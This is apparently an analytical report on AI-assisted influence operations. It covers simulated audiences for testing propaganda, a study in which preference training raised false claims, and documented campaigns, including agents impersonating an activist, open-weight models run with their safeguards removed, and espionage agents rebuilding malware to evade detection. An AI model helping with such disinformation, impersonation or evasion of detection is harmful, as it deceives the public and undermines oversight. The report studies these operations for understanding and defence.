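The same study found that the model overestimated the size of the effects. This may not matter for choosing between stories, as long as the model still ranks the best one first. A more serious weakness for a campaign is that GPT-4 was poor at predicting how effects differ between demographic groups, so it would be an unreliable guide for an operator who wanted one message for young mothers and another for pensioners. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes this weakness in an earlier version of the study, and adds that the model's predictions correlated poorly with field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings.

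Other studies also find that models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated experiments on foreign-policy decisions. The simulated participants moved in the same direction as the human ones in all three experiments on individuals and in five of six comparisons between groups. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), models correctly predicted the outcomes of 78 per cent of 276 field experiments. They were less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects for influence operations.

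Clicks are harder to predict than opinions, because people don't always click on what they say they like. Jung and An tested models on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines. Upworthy had tried both headlines in each pair on randomly chosen readers, for the same article, and one had clearly drawn more clicks. When asked which headline it would click as a reader, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, picked the winner 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Anthropic's much more powerful Opus 5.5 picked the winner 72.1 per cent of the time when asked which headline had the higher click rate. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on Upworthy's click records, it reached 86.5 per cent.

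The untrained small model tended to choose headlines with a question mark, although readers generally clicked on these less. In one pair, both it and Opus chose a headline about Batman that ended in "What gives?" Only 0.27 per cent of readers had clicked on it, compared with 1.20 per cent for the alternative. This pair is in the last row of the earlier table, so a live test with 1,350 views of each headline would probably have corrected both models.

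These pairs were relatively easy because the researchers had left out pairs with close results. When the trained model had to pick the best of all the headlines for an article, about four on average, it succeeded 46 per cent of the time. Training helped less with other behaviour. An untrained model that had seen the reader's history predicted clicks on news stories about as well as the trained one, and neither was very good at predicting how long people would watch a video.

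Training a simulated audience on records of real behaviour therefore helps in some cases, but someone has to collect the records, which was the small network's original problem. The network could use public data, but clicks on an American website from a decade ago may be of little help in predicting what worries parents in Marrow Bay.

An operator with a simulated audience might check it against a real poll and trust it if the answers matched. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this check can mislead. They had three language models answer as each of the 59,508 people, from 62 countries, in an experiment on 11 climate interventions. The models predicted individual answers nearly as accurately as simple statistical formulas fitted to human data. But their estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by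 about 9 percentage points, twice the formulas' error. Showing the models examples from similar people made their answers more realistic but their effect estimates less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

The errors were largest for behaviour. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11). The correlation was much stronger among the simulated ones, at 0.39 for the model whose results the researchers describe in detail. A campaign that wanted people to do something, such as stop drinking tap water, could easily mistake agreement for action. Simulated people may also be too easy to persuade. Jung and An cite a study in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy.

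Li and Ji used small, older models, so today's errors may be smaller. But more capable models aren't automatically better at simulating people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on research by Binz and colleagues, who compared "base" models, which have only learned to continue text, with the assistants that companies build from them. The base models got better at simulating people with each generation, while the gap between them and the assistants kept growing. One explanation is that companies train assistants to give helpful, logical answers, which real people often don't give.

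For now, a simulated audience is most useful for discarding weak ideas before a live test. Zhu and colleagues recommend that scientists use it in roughly this way, to decide which treatments are worth trying on people. A campaign could do the same and use its few thousand real views to test two stories instead of twenty. It would still be relying on studies whose messages mostly came from researchers or a known publisher, and residents may react differently to a stranger in their neighbourhood group.

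### Training a model to win over a simulated audience

Besides choosing between finished messages, an operator can train the model on the ones that test best, so that it writes more like them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied how this training affects the messages' truthfulness. The name refers to a bargain in which competitors gain an advantage by giving up something that everyone values.

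The researchers trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. Twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on the messages and each chose one, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the personas' comments. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

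GPT-4o then compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles to look for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for the second method.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
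| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, in the first row, is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, from about one post in 60 to one in 21. Llama's posts on the same task became more accurate and won more often, so popularity with this audience didn't depend on making things up. Some of the falsehoods were small. In one example, a trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave the number as at least 78.

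It's unclear whether the false claims helped the messages win. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won only 50.5 per cent of their contests, almost no improvement. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so some of the errors may have come from the extra training itself, regardless of which messages the audience picked. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help settle this.

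Real people judged only Llama's sales pitches. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9 per cent. This supports using the simulated audience to predict people's preferences, but participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, without having to buy anything. The study did not test the political statements or social media posts on people, though false claims in these would matter most to an influence operation.

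The finding is a warning mainly to honest users, since an operator who already plans to lie has little reason to care about a few extra falsehoods. A charity or a local candidate could tell a model to stick to the facts, train it on whatever gets the best response, and end up publishing invented details nobody asked for.

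## How autonomous are the operations found so far?

Most documented AI-assisted campaigns are at level 2, where software writes and publishes posts according to a fixed plan. A few from 2026 appear to be at level 3, where agents run accounts and choose what those accounts do. There is no good public evidence yet of level 4, where agents share what they learn and adapt as a group. The evidence is also weaker for campaigns with more reported autonomy. AI companies have read the instructions behind several of the simpler campaigns, but public information about the most autonomous ones comes mainly from unnamed officials.

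### The GoLaxy documents

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a special adviser at Vanderbilt University's national security institute, a link to PDFs in Mandarin. They appeared to be internal papers from GoLaxy, the Chinese firm whose profiling system Kunst and colleagues describe. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were, then asked Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, to help him interpret the 399 pages. Goldstein and Benson have since made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

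The papers describe a language model that uses the firm's psychological profiles to play personas, each designed for a single target. The personas are supposed to hold conversations and adjust to the target's replies, which would put the system at level 3 or higher. The files also list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

A dossier shows that a company studied someone, but not that a persona ever wrote to them or changed their mind. The claim that personas were already in use in Hong Kong and Taiwan comes from the same papers, some of which are slide presentations. A firm that sells to the state has an obvious reason to describe a prototype as a working product.

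According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), researchers who later examined the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files found them at an early stage of development and saw no sign of sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that comment, like and repost by themselves, but fully autonomous versions still seemed to be largely in testing. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the company wanted to build, but not of what it had running.

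GoLaxy is also one of many firms in what Ohlberg describes as a large Chinese market for monitoring and steering public opinion. The market grew after a 2016 directive made government offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to online criticism. Courts, hospitals and universities all buy these services. The commenting systems on sale are mostly tools for managing human commenters. One product's three main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. Ohlberg expects generative AI to matter more abroad than at home, because Chinese operators have plenty of commenters who write Chinese but few who write good English.

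GoLaxy denied the allegations when The New York Times asked for comment, and did not answer The Record's questions. While the Times was reporting the story, Goldstein saw pages disappear from the company's website, including a section on its relationships with government. The deletions suggest that GoLaxy wanted to hide those relationships, although it had once publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. They provide little evidence about whether the personas worked.

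### Three automated pipelines

AI companies have better evidence about autonomy because they can read what an operator asked a model to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, three of which relied on automated pipelines.

The most productive operation found so far published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Anthropic traced all the articles to a single Claude account. The operator's software requested every article in the same format, with fixed lengths and a set number of links, so that it could publish the results automatically. Some articles were new, and others were real journalists' stories that Claude had rewritten with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. About 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts then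 promoted the articles.

Anthropic attributes the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, and believes that its politics changed depending on who was paying. It found signs of a client with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but couldn't identify the client and found no evidence that a government was in charge. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about that conflict within three minutes of each other. This is typical of level 2, where the software can vary the tone for each site but can't detect that publishing everything at once looks suspicious.

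Most of the articles drew little visible engagement from real people. Anthropic says this is because it disrupted the network before an audience could form. That can only be part of the explanation, since the sites went up in mid-2025 and all the disruptions in Anthropic's report date from December 2025 or later. The network therefore had at least eleven weeks after the September incident to find readers.

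The Malaysian operation was a product for sale, which Anthropic links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse". It used census data and millions of voter records to target people in all 222 of the country's parliamentary constituencies. The operators used Claude to rewrite news and invent allegations against an opposition politician, but much of Claude's work was programming the dashboards and the software that controlled the accounts.

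This botnet is also level 2, because people set its targets even though an AI wrote its code. A customer could set the number of artificial views each politician should receive, and someone asked for a million on the Malaysian prime minister's account, which the software then tried to deliver. The dashboards recorded likes and views in the millions for one senior official, but these are the operator's own figures and Anthropic couldn't check them. If the platform was manufacturing the views, they might not represent any real viewers. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had reached real communities, or that the firm had won the contract it wanted from Malaysia's communications regulator.

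One person in Bangladesh ran the smallest of the three with a program called "fake_news_3.py". It invented Bengali news that favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. Each run had Claude write 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, or at least 100 runs. The operator spread the requests over 29 Claude accounts. Other software turned the stories into videos, and a second script scheduled them on YouTube about a month ahead.

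Anthropic describes this operation as semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight. It couldn't respond to events, so a video scheduled a month ahead would appear even if a newspaper had since exposed the story as fake. Matching videos appeared on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok accounts, but Anthropic found no evidence that they spread any further. It also found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

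Anthropic's descriptions of the LKM and BBS cases include no reply from either company. Anthropic shared the addresses of the websites and fake accounts, so outsiders can examine those, but they can't read the prompts that link the sites and accounts to the two companies.

### The agent that impersonated an activist

The operation closest to level 3 in Anthropic's report is linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. At least four people involved worked for media outlets belonging to the group's political front. They shared an agent with long-term memory, in which they stored approved sources, banned words and the group's doctrine. The agent could then keep producing content without a person directing each session.

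The operators' most unusual use of the AI was to impersonate a real activist. They had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts never realised that they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

People still controlled much of the operation. A committee approved content, and a formal review process ran from correctors up to managers. Anthropic rates the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because the material spread through the group's own media and supporting accounts, and Anthropic couldn't confirm how much genuine engagement those accounts drew. The scale is also a poor measure of private conversations like those in this operation.

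In these nine cases, the more autonomous operations did not reach wider audiences. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state broadcasters carried the material and professional editors used Claude as a writing aid (level 1). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes operators who also worked through familiar channels, using fake journalists and a think tank.

### Meta's commenting network

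Meta sees campaigns after their operators have opened accounts and begun to post. In its August 2026 threat report, Meta described a network based in Israel, from which it had removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It judged that the network worked for hire, probably for several clients. The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in countries that included France, Togo, Angola and Australia.

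The operators surrounded the main accounts with clusters of automated accounts that used an outside company's AI model to write comments. The comments made the main accounts' posts look popular, which encourages a platform to show them to more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

The accounts matched each comment to the post it appeared under, but their task stayed the same. Meta doesn't describe them choosing whom to talk to or dropping an approach that wasn't working, so the network was probably at level 2. Meta didn't name a company behind the network, and nobody has been held accountable for it.

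About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The network had only 1,259 accounts of its own, so nearly all of these followers came from outside it, though some may still have been fake. It is also unclear from follower numbers whether the AI comments attracted people, because the operators had built the main accounts around divisive subjects such as immigration, which attract followers anyway.

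Meta found that every influence network in the report used generative AI, but this covers everything from a single fake profile photo to a fully automated production line. One Russian network gave its invented analysts AI-made faces, biographies and videos and spent about $6,400 on advertising, yet its Pages had only about 200 followers. Meta counts this network and the Israeli one in the same total, so the total shows how common the tools are but not who made the decisions. Meta wrote that it had not yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale".

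### The campaigns reported in September 2026

Three weeks later, Frenkel and colleagues reported in The New York Times that agents had run influence campaigns for Iran, China and two Israeli companies. The campaigns used Chinese open-weight models, in most cases with the safeguards turned off. According to American officials and security researchers, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. The officials said agents had handled every stage, including coordinating messages.

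If this is right, the campaigns were at level 3 and had one feature of level 4. Level 4 also requires agents to learn from people's reactions and change tactics together, and there is no public evidence that these agents did. The officials considered the campaigns crude.

The syndicated version of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them. Meta's August report describes an Iranian network with the same kind of personas and the same politics, which also tagged journalists and had 79,400 followers. The descriptions are so similar that they probably refer to the same operation, although neither source connects them.

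Meta's version is much less striking. Meta removed only 35 accounts, which a few people could run by hand. It described operators who managed meme accounts and created some of their content with AI, and it didn't mention agents. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of the operators' attempts to collaborate with politicians and news outlets had succeeded, and that engagement was "meaningful but limited". Axios thought the tactics weren't especially new.

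The officials may have had intelligence about the operators' computers that Meta lacked or chose not to publish. The campaign may also have had many more accounts on other platforms. But people may have run these accounts with some help from AI, and the word "agent" may have been applied to them only later. Until someone publishes technical evidence that agents ran the accounts, we can't use the 80,000 followers to show what agents can achieve.

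The syndicated article adds to the confusion by shortening a quotation from Meta. It quotes Meta describing AI as part of systems that can produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but leaves out the next words, "per unit of output". LKM's pipeline also needed very little human work per article, but a person had designed all of it.

The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026) and an article in The Jerusalem Post appeared the day after the Times's story. Both relayed the Times's reporting, so neither is independent confirmation.

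### IntelEye's explanation

One of the two Israeli companies, IntelEye, did answer. Former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded the Tel Aviv firm in 2023. An American security official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts about Israel's coming election. Some of the content supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and some opposed him.

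IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts, only about 1,000 of which worked, and handed them over to agents based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents used the accounts to comment on posts and boost engagement, without much success. Maor Sellek, a co-founder of IntelEye, said the company "does not operate influence campaigns". According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, he described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and how to detect such misuse.

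Sellek confirms the most important technical point, that autonomous agents controlled around 1,000 accounts on real platforms, although he has good reason to make the project sound harmless and ineffective. This is the best-attributed evidence of a level 3 operation so far, because a named person from the company described it on the record.

His description also conflicts with the official's on how the campaign got its accounts. If IntelEye bought them, the agents didn't create them. If nine out of ten were unusable, a shortage of good accounts limited this operation, as it would limit the bottled-water company in Marrow Bay. The weak results could be due to the agents' comments, the poor accounts or the platforms' defences, and Sellek's description isn't detailed enough to distinguish between these.

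Posting comments on both sides of an election argument could have been a test, a demonstration for a future customer, or an attempt to make the argument angrier. The purpose doesn't affect the level of autonomy. It also made little difference to the Israelis who read the comments, since they had no way of knowing they might be part of an experiment.

| Operation | Main evidence | Likely level | Known audience |
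|---|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy | Leaked company papers | 3 or higher in its plans, 2 at most in practice | None shown |
| LKM's news sites | Prompts that Anthropic read | 2 | Little engagement |
| Malaysian platform | Prompts that Anthropic read | 2 | None confirmed; the operator's figures are unverified |
| Bangladeshi script | Prompts that Anthropic read | 2 | None confirmed beyond the accounts that carried the videos |
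| Agent posing as an activist | Prompts that Anthropic read | 3, with human approval | The activist's contacts; otherwise unknown |
| Israel-based commenting network | Account data that Meta holds | 2 | About 248,000 Instagram followers, an unknown share of them real |
| Iranian campaign in the United States | Unnamed officials | 3 if they are right, 1 or 2 on Meta's description | Nearly 80,000 followers |
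| IntelEye | An unnamed official and the company's co-founder | 3 | Poor results, according to the company |

### What each investigator can see

These cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic sees only campaigns that use Claude, and it published its "most notable and novel" findings, so the published cases are probably more advanced than ordinary misuse. But Anthropic may also miss some of the most capable operators, because more careful ones have a reason to avoid Claude if Anthropic may be monitoring its use.

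Anthropic also can't directly see what happens to a campaign after it goes live, so it has to rely on public research and other companies' data. A low engagement figure in its report can mean that few people were interested in the content, that Anthropic stopped the operator early, or that the investigators didn't find all the places where the content appeared.

Platforms such as Meta can see when an account logs in, what it posts and which other accounts behave similarly, but they usually can't see who or what chose the content. A comment from a fixed pipeline may look identical to one an agent chose to write. Meta maintains that behavioural signals still expose AI-run networks, but its report covers only the networks it caught, so it can't show how many it missed.

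When an operation uses an open-weight model, there may be no company that sees the prompts. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that operators can run such models on private hardware, where no developer can shut them down. Autonomous campaigns are also most likely to appear on these models, because operators can remove the safeguards. To learn about operations that use them, outsiders have to rely on intelligence agencies, leaks or confessions, which is how the GoLaxy and IntelEye cases became public.

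Sharing information closes some of the gaps. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operator in Kenya who was producing political tweets in batches of 50, and another led Meta to the Russian network with the invented analysts. Independent researchers can also trace a campaign's websites and servers. The Citizen Lab's *Research Note* (2026) used this kind of evidence to identify a training programme that the Israeli firm BlackCore gave to government employees in Angola. The programme included launching a supervised influence operation.

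Evidence from outside an operation shows who was involved better than it shows how much an AI decided. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced thousands of posts supporting the chipmaker Nvidia and its chief executive to an Israeli operation that claims to have closed. Paid staff, a script or a group of agents could each have produced that many posts.

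### The October 2026 judgement

A month after the Times article, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues judged that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. The two accounts are compatible, because the researchers treat the properties of a swarm as matters of degree, and the Times campaigns appear to have had only some of them. The campaigns used many agents, which coordinated and reportedly did several different jobs. But there is no evidence that the agents kept stable identities over time or changed their behaviour in response to the public. The people who discovered the campaigns also considered them crude, which makes it harder to describe them as operating "at scale".

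The judgement is based on what investigators have documented, so it can't rule out swarms that nobody has noticed. A swarm that worked well would be harder to find than LKM's synchronised websites. But a campaign that changes many people's minds has to reach many people, including journalists and researchers who look for such campaigns. A small swarm could easily stay hidden in a few private groups, but it would have more trouble doing so if it dominated a national debate.

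Anthropic's findings on hacking are another reason to take the lack of evidence seriously. The same September report describes a Russian espionage operation whose agents checked whether security software had detected their malware and, if it had, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic can therefore recognise agents that adapt by themselves when they run on Claude, but it described nothing comparable in its nine influence cases. The difference may lie in the feedback, since a hacker's agent can find out within minutes whether its malware is detected, while an agent trying to change people's minds has only likes and replies to go on.

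## Which operations reached a real audience, and how?

A campaign's output is how much it publishes, and its reach is how many people outside the campaign see any of it. AI has made output easy to produce, but every post still needs a way to reach readers. A new fake account has almost none, because it has no followers and no popular posts that would lead a platform's ranking system to promote it.

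Suppose the bottled-water company's 1,000 accounts in Marrow Bay post 10,000 replies in a day and each reply gets three views. That makes 30,000 views, some of them from the company's other accounts. A single local newspaper article with 30,000 readers would reach at least as many people, and they would have more reason to trust it than the replies.

Ben Nimmo, who created the Breakout Scale and later joined OpenAI, spoke to Michigan Public (2024) when OpenAI published some of its first cases. He said AI helped operators write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way. Cases from 2026 provide a test of his claim.

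### A hoax in Peruvian schools

In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation it named Dark Clark. It is the widest-reaching influence operation the company has come across, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators worked across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation and partly to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

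In May 2026, by their own account, they emailed schools in Lima, Peru, from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish report about it prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

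OpenAI rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale because a far-right Polish politician had responded to it. OpenAI had never disrupted an operation at that level before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating depends on who responded, not on how many people heard the story. The politician may have needed little persuading about Bandera, and the response doesn't show that anyone in Latin America thought worse of Ukraine.

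AI contributed little to this reach. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. But Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also used it to forge supposedly leaked documents and write audio scripts. Some of this material appeared online, and at least some of the operation's claims spread far enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

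The operators also ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They used a persona named "Mia Clark" to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

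Unlike an automated content farm, the centre had people doing real research, and the deception was about who employed them. Honest articles about India and Latin America do Russia little obvious good, so the operators may have been building the centre's reputation for later use. However, the Category Five rating came from the school hoax.

The internal reports helped expose the operation, but they are unreliable evidence of its success. Although OpenAI confirmed that articles about the school events had appeared in the press, it also found that the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

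Some of the operators' claims overlap with the work of Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the organisation behind the Internet Research Agency. The operators took credit for a fabricated story about Argentina's president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs, but investigators had previously linked that story to Politology. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the operators and Politology were the same organisation.

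Politology's methods suggest that people still do much of this work, even though the network also paid for AI. Lautman describes an investigation that identified more than 60 of its operatives, who recruited journalists and paid local media to publish stories. Other investigators found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to its coordinator in the Central African Republic.

### Articles by invented journalists

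The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, tried to reach readers in two ways. The operators invented seven journalists and pitched online publications long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

OpenAI found nearly 100 published or republished articles in about a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. It rated the articles Category Four, the level for mainstream media. The operation's comments drew few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI rated them Category Two. The same people used the same AI model for both the articles and the comments, so their skill or budget probably doesn't explain the difference.

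Most of the outlets that published the articles were small or medium-sized, so Category Four is a generous rating. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people opened the articles. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can sign up and publish without editorial review. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, is a stronger example because it published at least 21 articles under four of the fake names. It has since taken down the author pages.

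Nearly 100 articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, which one competent writer could manage without AI. LKM's network of fake news sites published about 90 times as many, but most drew little visible engagement.

The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the emails to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped them produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled with this much more a few years earlier. If he is right, AI helped the operation reach more readers by getting its articles past editors.

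### Newsrooms that already had an audience

Anthropic banned four accounts whose users fed Claude's work into Russian state-owned or state-funded outlets, including the broadcaster RT and several editions of the news agency Sputnik. The users were media workers, and Claude did the kind of work a sub-editor does. Because they worked with state media, they didn't need to get material past an outside editor to reach an audience.

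A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them, which made one source look like several independent ones. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

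A contractor used Claude to write in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik, and also supplied content to a supposedly independent Telegram channel that presented Kremlin messages as local commentary. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to write on-screen captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, drawing partly on material from Russia's foreign intelligence service and defence ministry. Anthropic confirmed that at least some of this output went on air.

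Anthropic could match Claude's output to published items ranging from broadcast copy to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, but it couldn't tell what share of the outlets' work had passed through Claude. The outlets already had audiences before their staff used AI. Claude let one employee do much more, but banning four accounts doesn't stop RT from broadcasting, and its editors could have filled the same airtime without AI.

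### Campaigns that didn't spread

Social media campaigns without an established outlet mostly did worse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs as an attempt to dominate technological competition. Its operators told ChatGPT to include only President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping.

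OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own activity, and it didn't think the campaign had shifted public opinion. The posts could have had a ready audience, because the operators had picked subjects that Americans were already arguing about, and many people had real worries about electricity prices.

OpenAI has a stake in this. It depends on data centres, and accounts connected to the second group appeared to be targeting it with false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It would have had a reason to exaggerate the threat, so its finding that the campaigns failed is fairly believable. The finding doesn't justify dismissing local opposition to data centres, which existed before these accounts did.

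The Kenyan operator who produced political tweets in batches of 50 had no more success. The tweets praised a minister for stopping an electricity price rise and claimed the opposition was falling apart. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One because it stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

### A Russian site before and after AI

None of these cases shows what the same operation would have done without AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Generative propaganda* by studying DC Weekly. The site posed as an American news outlet and had fictional journalists, but it belonged to a Russian influence operation.

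Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. Then the operators began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers dated the change to around 20 September because some published articles contained notes from the model, including one about the article's critical tone toward American support for the war in Ukraine.

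The researchers collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. The increase would have looked larger compared with the two months just before the switch, when output had fallen. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, with more on crime, guns and international news. The researchers couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

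Researchers surveyed 880 American adults using 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small and could have been due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

AI therefore let the operators publish far more without a measurable loss of quality, even though the older articles were copies of other outlets' finished work. That is useful to a propagandist. But survey participants were given an article to read, and the study didn't measure how many real readers the extra articles attracted.

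A few of DC Weekly's stories reached a large audience. The site helped spread more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. The best known claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media posts repeated the claim, some of them by members of the US Congress. That would put DC Weekly in at least Category Five.

The operators had crafted these stories carefully. Wack and colleagues think the thousands of rewritten articles served mainly as a backdrop. A reader who followed a link to the yacht story would have found what looked like a working newspaper, so the extra articles could help the campaign even if hardly anyone read them.

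### Does distribution matter more than automation?

OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny, it concluded that those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Bogus Bylines is the best evidence for this, because one group of operators tried both methods. LKM's little-read news sites and the China-linked accounts also fit the pattern.

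However, part of the pattern comes from how OpenAI measures reach. On the Breakout Scale, operations that place articles in mainstream media score higher by definition. Investigators can also find a published article with a search engine, while a conversation in a private group may leave no public trace. Companies don't apply the scale uniformly either. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi fake-news operation Category Three and the Malaysian platform Category Two, although it couldn't confirm a wider audience for either.

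Early bans could bias the comparison more seriously, because they can stop a campaign before it finds an audience and would affect automated campaigns most. An operator who needs a model for every comment has to stop or find another model after a ban, but a published article stays online until the outlet removes it.

The time each operation had before someone exposed it gives a rough check.

| Operation | Main route to readers | Time before exposure | Known reach |
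|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian platform | Fake X accounts and its own news site | Under 4 months for the site | None confirmed |
| Dark Clark's school hoax | Schools, then the press | About 5 months | Press in two countries and a politician's response |
| Bogus Bylines' articles | Existing news outlets | 15 months | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| International Burke Institute | Its own website, social media and Telegram channels | Up to 18 months | Few views on most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
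| DC Weekly | Its own website and allied accounts and outlets | About 30 months | Tens of thousands of posts about the yacht story |

Anthropic may have stopped the Malaysian platform too soon for anyone to judge its reach. That explanation doesn't apply to the International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed it in August 2026. Its website had existed since February 2025, so it had more time to find an audience than Bogus Bylines did.

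The institute also shows that a respectable front isn't enough to win an audience. Its website claimed experts such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mostly to write posts promoting the site, and those posts typically got few views. The institute was trying to attract its own readers instead of using an outlet that already had some. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

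A front organisation that the United Arab Emirates apparently controlled had no confirmed success. Its operator used Claude to copy the identity of a real Swiss organisation and to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The operator also ran about 300 fake influencer accounts. Anthropic couldn't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

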